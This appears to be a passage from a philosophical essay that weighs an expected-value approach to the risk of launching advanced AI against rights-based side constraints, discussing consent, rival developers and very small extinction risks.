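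A vote raises another difficulty. If the analyst gives the extra weight only to people who have not agreed, each yes lowers the average weight. With k at 1,000, the highest acceptable risk is 3.3% if nobody agrees, 7.8% if 60% of people do, and about 25% if 90% do. The analyst will therefore let a developer impose more risk on a woman who refuses if more of her neighbours agree. Some readers will think a vote should work this way. Others will say that her claim not to be endangered is just as strong however many of her neighbours agree.

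### Why a right is not a large number

Many people who believe in rights would reject the calculation however large k was. Suppose a surgeon has several dying patients who need different organs, and a healthy visitor's organs would save them all. If the visitor's death counts ten times as much as a patient's, the surgeon should leave him alone when there are nine patients and kill him when there are eleven. Few people who think that killing him would be wrong expect the answer to change at the eleventh patient. On their view, his right limits which options she may consider, regardless of how many patients she could save. Nozick called such a right a side constraint.

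The difference is clearest when breaking the rule would prevent someone else from committing a worse violation. In the earlier example, a company could launch a system with a 10% risk of extinction to prevent a rival's launch with a 20% risk. The company's launch carries 800 million expected deaths and the rival's 1.6 billion. Neither has anyone's consent, so an analyst who weights all the deaths equally will prefer the company's launch at any value of k. A believer in side constraints says the company may not endanger everyone itself, even to prevent a rival from endangering them more.

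The analyst could try to copy this result by having each company give extra weight only to the deaths it causes. With k at 10, the company would count its own 800 million expected deaths as 8 billion, more than the rival's 1.6 billion, and hold back. But if its system carried a 1% risk, its weighted count would be only 800 million and it would launch, whereas an absolute constraint would still forbid launching. The calculation would also no longer estimate the best launch date for everyone alive, as Bostrom intended, because each company would get a different answer.

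The two views also treat consent differently. In the calculation, a person's agreement makes it less bad to endanger her. On the other view, her agreement gives others a permission they lacked, as when a patient agrees to an operation.

### When the right costs many lives

The rival's launch is a hard case for people who believe in side constraints, because on average 800 million more people die if the company holds back. They can sensibly reply that the company should warn the public and press governments to stop the rival, and that a company's claim to be the safer one deserves suspicion, but these replies change the example. If the rival could not be stopped and there was no time to ask anyone, a strict believer in side constraints would have to accept the extra deaths. Nozick himself left open whether a constraint may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

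Many philosophers hold that rights give way when respecting them would have extremely bad consequences. They then have to say how bad, which is about as difficult as choosing k. Their view still differs from a calculation with a large weight, because neither a small improvement in the odds nor a great many small benefits added together would justify overriding a right. Only an emergency would, and a developer who claimed one would have to show that there was no time to ask people first.

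Very small risks raise the opposite problem. A launch with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would shorten the average person's expected life by about 21 minutes. Suppose most voters refused it, although it would have saved most of the 62 million people who die each year. Margolis observes that we usually think it selfish to demand that others bear large burdens to spare us a trivial infringement of our rights, even when we are entitled to. Unlike a patient who refuses a blood transfusion, these voters would shorten not only their own lives but also those of people who voted yes.

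Defenders of consent can answer that no developer could show that the risk was that small, and that voters who believed the figure would probably agree to it. Both answers are plausible, but neither settles the question of principle, which is what should happen if voters believed the figure and still refused. A defender could say that rights against tiny risks are weak and that a government might rightly overrule the voters, as McCarthy's theory allows. Or she could say that the public has the final word on its own survival, even when its mistake costs millions of lives.

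At a 10% risk, Margolis's complaint about selfishness has much less force, because a one-in-ten chance of death is not a trivial infringement of anyone's rights. The expected-value analyst then has the awkward cases to explain. If she gives consent no extra weight, her formula would let a company launch in secret at a 96% risk, provided that the survivors could expect to live long enough. She can avoid that result by counting other harms, such as the loss of future generations, or by being more averse to risk. But if her formula still favored the launch after those adjustments, she would have to say that the refusal of everyone on Earth was no reason against it.
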